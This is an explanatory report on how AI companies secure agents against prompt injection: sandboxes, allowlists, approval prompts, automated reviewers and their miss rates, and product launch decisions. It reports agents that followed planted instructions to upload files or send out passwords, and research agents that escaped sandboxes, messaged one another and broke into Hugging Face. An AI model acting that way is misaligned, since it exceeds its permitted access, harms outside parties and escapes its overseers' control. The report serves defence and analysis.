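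A formal agreement could add inspections, but it may be illegal. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat competitors' promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, may forbid such agreements. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the firm thinks companies may need the government's involvement or a new law. In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development (WKAR, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, 2026).

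Smaller companies fear that a joint slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told WKAR that his institute's model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic and that a freeze would keep it there. Nick Frosst of the Canadian developer Cohere said a private slowdown would favour the laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Both have an obvious interest in the outcome, as do the leaders who want the slowdown. Their objection applies less to a shared access rule than to a freeze on progress, since a small company could also require its agent to ask before paying. A rule that required expensive testing would be harder on small companies.

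Some analysts doubt that the United States needs a joint deal with China before slowing AI development, but their reasoning doesn't apply well to decisions about access. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the gap might barely change. But a company can let an existing agent into a mailbox without copying anyone, so a company that keeps its own agent out of private accounts does nothing to slow a rival that lets its agent in.

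## What do sandboxes and access limits cost?

With every control now in use, the agent leaves some tasks unfinished, works more slowly, asks more of its user, or needs more computing power or engineering work. AI companies would have less reason to race if they could make agents safe without these drawbacks. A useful way to compare the controls is by which of the three elements in Willison's rule each one removes: the private data, the untrusted content or the way to send data out.

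### Sandboxes

In the bicycle light errand, the sandbox might be a temporary cloud computer where the assistant opens the shops' pages and runs any code it needs. That protects the user's computer but removes none of the three parts. An assistant in a sandbox can still leak the user's mail if it has a mailbox connector and an open internet connection. To prevent theft, the sandbox must also limit access to files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a programming agent needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys a programmer uses to log in to other computers. Without the file limit, it could escape from the sandbox and regain network access.

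Stronger isolation usually makes a product less convenient. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three designs, including those of Claude's chat product and Claude Code. The chat product runs code in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that resets each session. This is safe for the user, but the code cannot work on the files on her computer. Claude Code runs on the user's machine under restrictions enforced by the operating system. This adds little delay, but the user has to understand the commands that still need her approval.

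Cowork is for people who may not understand such commands, so Anthropic at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out, so that only the code the agent executes stays in the virtual machine. Business customers also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can collect activity logs afterwards, which Anthropic admits is not the same as live monitoring.

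Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stronger isolation for the company's research took substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay.

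But a sandbox can save the user's attention. Claude Code normally asks before it changes a file or runs most commands. Inside a sandbox it can do much of this without asking, and Anthropic found that permission requests fell by 84% in its internal use.

### Allowlists

An allowlist might let the assistant open three approved bicycle shops' websites and nothing else. An attacker could still plant a review with instructions to send a line of the user's mail to the attacker's website, but the allowlist would block the request. The list limits where the assistant can send data and how much untrusted content it reads. But if a fourth shop sells the light for €10 less, the user misses the lower price.

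The assistant could ask about each new site instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for approval the first time a command needs a new domain, and a command that cannot run in the sandbox goes through the ordinary approval process. An assistant that did this while comparing eight shops could interrupt its user eight times.

A simple allowlist checks where data is going, but not what it contains or who will receive it. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that such a rule can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved site but not from oversharing with an approved one. For example, if an approved shop lets customers post public questions, a hijacked assistant could post the user's mail there for the attacker to read.

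Someone outside Anthropic found a flaw of this kind in Cowork. Cowork needs Anthropic's own servers to work, so its allowlist has to include them. The attack used a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. The company now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the site can do, so someone has to check what each site can do before adding it.

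Tran and colleagues propose a checkpoint beside every agent that would apply fixed rules to simple requests and use a model only for questions that depend on context, such as whether a restaurant needs to know about a customer's health. This would save computing, but they present it as a reference design, not a finished product.

### Stored pages and logged-out browsing

Limiting the assistant to stored pages, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does, closes one way for data to leak, but the assistant can still access untrusted content and private data. A user shopping for a bicycle light has to check the current price and stock and pay for it herself. If she only wants to know how bright the light should be, she loses almost nothing.

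The Frontier Model Forum describes a milder restriction that lets an agent automatically fetch only web addresses already in a public index. This blocks automatic requests to an address that an attacker invented to leak a password. Ordinary product pages are probably in the index, so the agent keeps most of its access to current prices, but it may lose pages that are new or made for one visitor.

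Some developers offer a logged-out mode, which instead removes access to private data. The assistant browses the live web without the user's passwords or accounts, so a malicious page can steal much less. It can still compare today's prices, but it cannot order from the user's account or look for the receipt, so she has to find the name of the old light herself.

Read-only access lets an assistant read the user's connected accounts but not change them. This prevents wrong orders and forwarded mail, but it also means the assistant can't make purchases for the user. It protects against data theft less well than its name suggests, because an assistant that can also open live pages can still leak what it reads by putting it in the web addresses it requests.

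### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A company can also give the assistant narrower access. For the errand, this might be a token that opens only messages from bicycle shops and expires after an hour, along with permission to make one payment of up to €40. The token would be useless to anyone who stole it the next day. A planted instruction could still cause some harm during that hour, but it could not expose the user's bank statements.

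Short-lived permissions subject users to repeated requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that much of an agent's value lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, which fit badly with permissions that end after each task. Narrow permissions also face a technical obstacle. Anthropic (2026) told NIST, the American standards agency, in March that an agent may need access to only some emails or permission to pay only certain recipients, but that the protocols connecting agents to services support such fine limits unevenly.

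Keeping passwords away from the agent avoids part of the problem. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the password for the site that stores the programmer's code. It has a limited credential that works only with a program outside the sandbox. That program checks the agent's request, for example to confirm that it is sending code only to the permitted place, and then adds the real password. An attacker who takes over the sandbox still can't copy the password. Anthropic had to build this program specially, and it warns that such custom parts have proved weaker than the well-tested isolation software around them.

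Narrow permissions also leave some routes open. In its letter to NIST, Anthropic imagined an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent breaks no rule, and the company that denied it email access probably didn't think of calendars as a way to send messages.

### Asking the user

An assistant that asks before each sensitive action gives a person the chance to block it. In the errand, it might stop before opening the mailbox, visiting each new shop and paying. This takes time, and Anthropic argues in its letter that if every action needs approval, much of the efficiency gain is lost and the person might as well do the task themselves.

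People also stop reading the questions, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found early in 2026 that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

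The testers worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with automated review. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

The decline during a session can make a stricter setting less safe. Suppose one setting asks the user only before payments and outgoing messages, which comes to a few requests a day, while another asks before every action, which comes to more than 50. If the rates from the experiment applied, she would stop 17% of the dangerous payments and messages under the looser setting, but only 5% of all dangerous actions under the stricter one. The looser setting would then stop more dangerous actions overall only if payments and messages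 made up more than about 30% of them.

Users can also bypass strict settings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point done this or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can run other programs. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which works only if they notice the problems in time.

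Asking fewer, better questions may help. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole jobs, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those users probably wanted the job done differently, but they must have read the plan. For the errand, one question that names the light, the shop and the total price is more useful than eight questions about web addresses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests without reading may create an "illusion of oversight", since the company's records will show that a human approved everything.

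Asking a person for approval also fails if the attacker fools that person. In an internal test in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee by email to paste a set of instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included a request, among routine steps, to read the employee's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

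### Automated monitoring

Companies are increasingly using another AI system to approve actions. This leaves all three parts of the rule in place and is meant to stop an attack as it happens. In the errand, the reviewer could check each action against the user's request for a bicycle light and block an attempt to forward her mail.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the pages the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text planted in those pages therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent cannot argue for its actions. A quick check covers each action that could do real damage, and a slower one reconsiders any action the quick check flags.

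Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. With the slower check added, the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the harmful ones. The 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions. In a task with 100 harmless actions, the quick check alone would wrongly block eight or nine, while the full reviewer would wrongly block something in about one such task in three. Claude usually finds another way to continue after a block.

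The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers had faced in the August experiment, far more than the testers did. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Among business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Neither comparison was randomized, and people who chose auto mode may have differed in skill or in their work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

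The cost of monitoring depends on how much the monitor reads. Anthropic says its reviewer uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and the company stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for them in August. OpenAI monitors its own research more thoroughly. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

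OpenAI cautioned that the compute needed for monitoring varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson linked the 20% figure to internal research, so the figure doesn't show how much compute it takes to monitor an assistant like ChatGPT, where many conversations involve no tools and need less checking.

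Monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This may be quick enough for a research job that runs for days, but an assistant can finish the bicycle light errand in a few minutes. A warning after that might help the user cancel the order, but it could not undo the leak of a password.

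### Separating instructions from data

Some researchers try to remove the cause of prompt injection by keeping the user's instructions separate from text written by strangers. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the errand, it would turn the user's request into a short program that finds the receipt, extracts the name of the light, looks up its price at each shop, and buys the cheapest if it costs less than €40. A separate component reads the pages and returns only values, such as a price. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and applies fixed rules about where it may go.

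A planted review might still get a false price into the program, but it can't add a step that forwards the mailbox. This protection comes from ordinary software and doesn't depend on a model detecting the attack. But the agent can't easily change its plan when it finds something unexpected, such as a shop that requires a new account or sells the light only as part of a set.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent change its plan within limits. Some limits come from the user's request, such as one order of at most €40. Others come from records of similar tasks and cover the tools, number of actions and number of tokens the agent normally uses. The software blocks any action that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool outside the normal set. If the agent uses more actions or tokens than 95% of similar tasks needed, the software holds the next action, tells the agent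 to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. An assistant that started sending messages during a shopping task would soon hit one of these limits.

Du and colleagues tested both designs and a simple tool allowlist that picks a fixed set of tools from the user's request. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and the second is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

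| Test | No defence | Tool allowlist | CaMeL | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap (14 kinds of real-world work) | 80.7 / 38.7 | 29.0 / 11.2 | 68.7 / 28.4 | 80.4 / 16.5 |
| AgentDyn (tasks that need changing plans) | 68.3 / 53.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 63.3 / 1.4 |
| AgentDojo | 86.0 / 62.5 | 34.5 / 3.4 | 42.5 / 0.2 | 83.6 / 0.0 |
| ASB | 77.8 / 46.8 | 56.8 / 9.5 | 44.8 / 19.0 | 80.0 / 0.0 |

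The agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's shopping tasks both with no defence and with RATION, but none with either of the strict designs, CaMeL and the tool allowlist. RATION's main measured drawback was extra computing. In DTap's telecommunications tasks, it used about a third more tokens than an agent with no defence.

RATION may work less well in practice than its results suggest. All of its authors have ties to Perplexity, which sells agents. They tested a simplified version of CaMeL on DTap. On ASB they switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual setup, which may help explain why so many attacks got past it there. They also ran every test except DTap on GPT-4.1, an old model. Nearly all the attacks in AgentDyn and AgentDojo failed against the newer GPT-5.4 without any defence, so on those tests a company using GPT-5.4 would take on the drawbacks of a defence and gain almost nothing.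 But on DTap, which they ran on GPT-5.4, 38.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence and one in six still succeeded with RATION.

Attackers who tailored their text to RATION did better. In the telecommunications tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mainly because they altered the tool descriptions that agents read. Restoring the original descriptions before each task cut the rate to 1.2%.

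RATION also reduced harm when there was no attacker. When a page the user had asked for was missing, an undefended agent acted unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by trying addresses nobody had mentioned. With RATION it never did, though the tests covered only two situations of this kind.

### Beyond the sandbox

Sandboxes and allowlists have both failed in practice. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone will not prevent more such failures as agents become more capable.

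By October 2026 much of the security industry had accepted that a sandbox is not enough. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, explains that agents often need outside tools, data and networks to do their work, so they can take unintended actions without breaking out. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that month that companies need systems whose behaviour they can observe and whose limits they can test. The heads of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and Box, which stores companies' files, quickly backed him. All three companies have a commercial interest because they sell products to businesses adopting agents. Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, told Sabin that an on-off switch cannot solve the problem. His team is building finer controls over what agents can access, as well as separate AI systems to watch them.

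The head of Coder, which sells working environments for programmers and their agents, disagrees about the cause. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he argues that many sandboxes are badly built, without the access controls and separated privileges that are normal in company networks. He favours a scale that scores each layer of a sandbox separately. A layer that enforces nothing gets the lowest score, and one that the program inside can ignore scores only slightly higher. Buyers could then tell a strong sandbox from a weak one before relying on it. But even a well-built sandbox has to let the assistant reach the mailbox and the shop to finish the errand, and a planted review can do harm through that access.

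New products may make the finer controls easier to adopt. At the end of September, Nvidia released OpenShell, free software that enforces fixed limits on what an agent can access, regardless of the agent's decisions. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, said the work was needed but was only a start. He expects technical staff to have "a lot more work" fitting such tools into their company's systems. He advises companies to let a small team try agents in a controlled environment first, then set the rules for data after seeing how employees use the agents.

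## How do companies decide what an AI product may do for its users?

Every security control makes a product less useful in some way, so a company has to decide how much risk to accept in return for what the product can do. OpenAI has explained this decision most fully for agent mode in Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025 and shut down the next summer.

### Launching Atlas with a known weakness

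When it launched the agent, OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that hidden instructions in a page or email could make it steal data from sites where the user was logged in, and that the safeguards would not stop every attack. OpenAI released agent mode as a preview and did not let the agent run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs on the computer. The agent also could not use saved passwords, according to a help page quoted in Willison's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). On sensitive sites such as banks, it was supposed to pause unless the user was watching.

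The day after the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He recommended the logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts, and the logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. By that advice, a user could let the agent add a bicycle light to her cart at a shop she trusts, but should not ask it to go through her inbox and do whatever seems necessary.

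Willison objected in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that this leaves security decisions to users, which he called an unfair burden on almost anyone. In his own quick test on GitHub and a banking site, the agent did not pause on either when he switched to another application, although OpenAI had just publicly described that safeguard. Other researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could steer the agent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

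### The argument of December 2025

Two months later OpenAI found a new class of attacks in its own testing and sent all Atlas users an agent trained to resist them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains why the company kept the product on sale. The post says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and that agent mode "expands the security threat surface".

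OpenAI argued for continuing because it could find attacks before criminals did. It had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. This attacker drafts an instruction to plant and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's simulated reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the instruction and tries again, repeating this many times before choosing a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its attacker to learn faster than they do. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

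Each discovery helps train the next version of the agent and improve the filters around it. OpenAI argued that this would make attacks harder and more expensive, and so reduce the harm to users even though some attacks would still work. Similarly, banks could prevent almost all payment fraud by refusing every unusual payment, but they accept some losses because customers want their cards to work.

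The argument holds if the agent is worth more to users than they will lose to the remaining attacks. If attackers fool one user in 2,000 each year, roughly the rate in the earlier illustration for a model from late 2025, and the average victim loses $5,000, the expected loss is $2.50 per user per year. That is about 1% of a year's subscription at $20 a month, so on those assumptions it would make sense for most people to keep the agent. But the post contains no figures for how often attacks succeeded, how much the update helped or what users had lost, so readers cannot check the comparison.

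Banks know fairly precisely what card fraud costs, because cardholders who see a strange charge on a statement dispute it. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, put the cost at about $34 billion worldwide in 2023, or 6.5 cents per $100 spent. American law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so the banks and shops that bear most of the loss have a reason to reduce it. A user whose AI agent leaks an email gets no statement showing the leak, and no comparable rule makes the developer repay her. OpenAI's comparison with scams is more accurate than one with card fraud, but it is less reassuring, since scam victims often don't report their losses or get the money back.

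Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that developers have not set clear boundaries on what the agent may do and whom it should obey. He doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Willison argued that in security 99% is a failing grade, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. But he saw an advantage in OpenAI's ability to watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly.

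### What OpenAI did next

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off live browsing, agent mode and other features. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most users did not need it. It extended the setting to personal accounts in June. In the February announcement OpenAI also introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for some features, including internet access for its programming agent. OpenAI said that safeguards across the industry did not yet fully address some of these risks, but that users should be able to decide whether to take them. It promised to remove each label once the feature was safe enough for general use.

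Later in February, OpenAI made agent mode more persistent with tedious jobs, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. This made the agent more useful but also exposed it to more text from strangers. If one email in 10,000 contained a planted instruction, an agent would have about a 0.1% chance of encountering one when reading ten emails and about a 3% chance when reading 300.

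In March OpenAI put more weight on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT the year before. It looked like an ordinary follow-up to a meeting about staff changes, but claimed that the assistant was authorized to send an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Filters usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie.

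The post compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer expects some customers to deceive her and so caps the refunds she can give. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard, called Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. This argument is stronger than December's because OpenAI doesn't have to find every attack first, though the safeguard still has to recognise the information.

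OpenAI closed Atlas in August because it struggled to win users, not because of these risks. Its newer agents can do more than Atlas could. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains that the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app can download files. Dots can sign in with saved passwords.

OpenAI removed two of the limits it had set a year earlier. This may be reasonable, since its newer models resist planted text much better in tests. But none of these posts specifies how low the attack success rate must be before the agent may use a saved password, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI widened access because security had improved.

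### Google's limits in Chrome

Google had more to lose than OpenAI, because most of the world's web traffic already goes through Chrome. It set out its safeguards before launching the agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls prompt injection an open challenge and says the aim is to make attacks "difficult and costly". OpenAI's reasoning is similar, but Google relies more on fixed limits.

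For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. In the bicycle light errand, the agent could read several shops' pages and fill in a form at one of them, but could not open the user's bank. The program that decides which sites go on the lists never sees the pages, so a planted review can't directly influence it. A separate rule lets the agent open a web address it has written itself only if the address is already publicly known, which makes it hard to leak a password by hiding it in the address. Google launched with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could act, because it wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks first.

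Google's testers concentrate on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and ads, and on attacks that cause lasting harm, such as a stolen password or an unauthorized payment. Google's agent must get the user's confirmation before it visits a banking or medical site or signs in with a stored password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, it tries to stop and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user.

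Like OpenAI, Google has widened access since. Its assistant Gemini Spark can now use accounts the user is logged in to and saved passwords, with consent, but it still returns payments to the user to complete, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja Gemini zrobi to za ciebie w Chrome. Co teraz potrafi?*

### Anthropic's staged release

Anthropic waited longest before a general release. In August 2025, it first offered its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive plan for individuals. Anthropic said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before general release and would widen access as its safety measures improved. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that users initially chose which sites Claude could visit and had to confirm purchases and anything it published, and that Anthropic blocked whole categories of sites, including financial services. New safeguards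 had roughly halved the success rate of attacks overall and cut it from 35.7% to zero for attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in hidden form fields.

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) gives Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement of the browser extension to the risks. Two days earlier, Willison had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed".

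Anthropic expanded access to 10,000 users in September (*Claude in Chrome release notes*) and offered a test version to all paying subscribers in December. General release to paying subscribers followed on 26 August 2026, a year after the pilot began. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced at the same time that Claude could now act without asking about each step, because an automated classifier checks every action first. Anthropic's tests the following month support this decision, since none of 1,100 attacks on a newer model's browser agent succeeded with safeguards on, although those attacks dated from an older model.

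A pilot this small cannot show how often criminals will attack. If 1% of the first 1,000 users met a well-made planted instruction in a year, and 11.2% of those attacks worked, as in Anthropic's tests at the time, there would be about one victim. With 10,000 users, there would be about 11. The pilot kept the number of possible victims low while Anthropic learned what people did with the extension, but the evidence on attacks had to come from deliberate testing.

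### Microsoft and Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can later search for anything they have seen on their screen. Microsoft planned to switch it on by default on a new line of PCs from 18 June. The screenshots stayed on the computer, and Microsoft presented this as enough protection. Researchers then showed that malicious software running on the PC could easily copy the text Recall had extracted from the screenshots.

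Less than three weeks before Microsoft announced Recall, Satya Nadella told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. On 7 June Microsoft made Recall optional, encrypted its database and required a face, fingerprint or PIN check to open it. On 13 June, the day its president testified to Congress about the company's security failures, Microsoft postponed the release and said it would test the feature with volunteers first. Ordinary users did not get Recall until April 2025. Microsoft could have made these changes before the announcement, so public criticism, and perhaps the hearing, probably influenced the company more than its internal rules did.

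When Microsoft began testing AI agents in Windows in late 2025, it left the feature off by default and let only a computer's administrator switch it on. It warned that text planted in a document could override an agent's instructions and cause it to leak data or install malware. It advised people to turn the feature on only if they understood those risks.

### The choices that recur

| Product | First users | How it is switched on | Main check on the user's behalf |
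|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas agent mode | Paying Mac users | User starts it; in large organisations an administrator must first allow Atlas | Pauses on sensitive sites |
| Chrome auto browse | Paying users in the United States | User starts it; workplaces need an administrator's policy | User confirms or completes payments |
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 subscribers | User installs it | User confirms purchases, at first |
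| Recall | Volunteer testers, after the delay | Off until the user opts in | Face, fingerprint or PIN to open it |
| Windows agents | Volunteer testers | Off until an administrator enables them | Separate workspace for the agent |

**Defaults** matter because many people never change them. Google sets them differently for reading and acting, which fits the greater harm an acting agent can do. When it added its Gemini assistant to Chrome for workplaces in October 2025, it left the assistant on unless the administrator had already disabled it, but blocked it for customers with a contract covering American health records (Google, 2025). Auto browse, which can click and type, reached workplaces in April 2026 as a feature that administrators could turn on (Still and Berschadski, 2026, *New ways to navigate the AI era with Google's enterprise platforms*).

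Letting an administrator turn an AI feature on or off puts the decision with someone who can read security reports and check activity logs. A household has nobody in that role. Even companies know less about the model than its developer, which can inspect the model's reasoning and continuously run attacks on it, as VentureBeat reports in *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*.

Requiring users to confirm payments is the most consistent choice among the browser agents, perhaps because a wrong payment is easy to notice and to blame on the developer. Confirming payments doesn't prevent data from leaking while the agent compares shops.

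Google also pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, up to $20,000 for breaking one of the security boundaries in Chrome's agent. Fixed limits make rewards easier to set, because a researcher can prove that the agent opened a site it should not have been able to reach, while the right price for a sentence that fools a model one time in 500 is harder to decide.

The remaining risk mostly falls on the customer. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it told users to weigh the trade-offs themselves, and its terms of use for Americans capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous year, whichever was more. For a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap was $240, which would cover a small mistaken purchase but not an emptied bank account. Courts may not enforce every such limit, and consumers in Europe have stronger rights.

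### Advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 Gartner, which advises large companies on technology, told them to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists its reasons, including planted instructions, mistaken purchases, stolen passwords and employees telling the browser to complete their security training. Gartner's main complaint was that the default settings favoured convenience over security. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre gave less absolute advice that month, warning that prompt injection might never be fully preventable and advising organisations to reduce the risk and limit the damage, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*.

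Gartner's advice to ban AI browsers was sensible for a company with sensitive records and no way to control what the browsers did, but critics thought it unworkable. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called it futile because AI had already spread through the software that companies use. Gartner defined an AI browser partly by its AI sidebar, and Thurrott's *Gartner* noted that Microsoft's Edge already met the definition and Chrome was heading the same way. Companies could easily do without Comet, but few could do without both Chrome and Edge. A ban may also lead staff to use AI tools in secret, and security teams already struggle to know which tools are in use, as Leland (2026) argues in *Why the Browser is Becoming Security's Front Line*. Leland works for Island, which sells browsers to businesses.

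Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the advice, but its wording is out of date. Atlas no longer exists, and the agents Gartner warned about are now features that administrators can switch off individually in ordinary browsers. Gartner's emphasis also seems to have shifted. At its 2026 conference for technology chiefs, an analyst compared controls to a car's brakes, which let the driver go fast safely, and suggested stricter data rules or limits on access to models, according to ITPro's *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*. Gartner also reported there that 71% of technology chiefs planned to deploy AI agents within a year, but only 21% had rules for governing AI in place. For a company without such rules, keeping the browser and leaving its agent switched off is still the cautious choice.

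## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic cut their own research agents off the live internet?

Developers train and test a new AI agent for months before any customer uses it, and they decide what it may access during that time. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic connected many of these agents to the live web. By the end of October, both had withdrawn most of that access because their agents had got into other organisations' systems.

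OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to give their research agents live internet access. Developers train browsing agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Real websites give the agent practice with pages that load badly or lack the expected button, and developers don't have to build the sites themselves. Some tests also need current facts, since last year's copy of a page cannot answer a question about this year's public spending. Live access makes safety tests more realistic too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treats that realism as a benefit the field has to weigh against the risks.

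### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks got out through flaws in shared internal software, left messages for one another and looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used login details they found online to break into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

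No person had told the agents to do this. Some wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI missed early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how serious this was, and the tests restarted. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on this test. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Instead, a security alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach two days later.

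OpenAI immediately stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the breach, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

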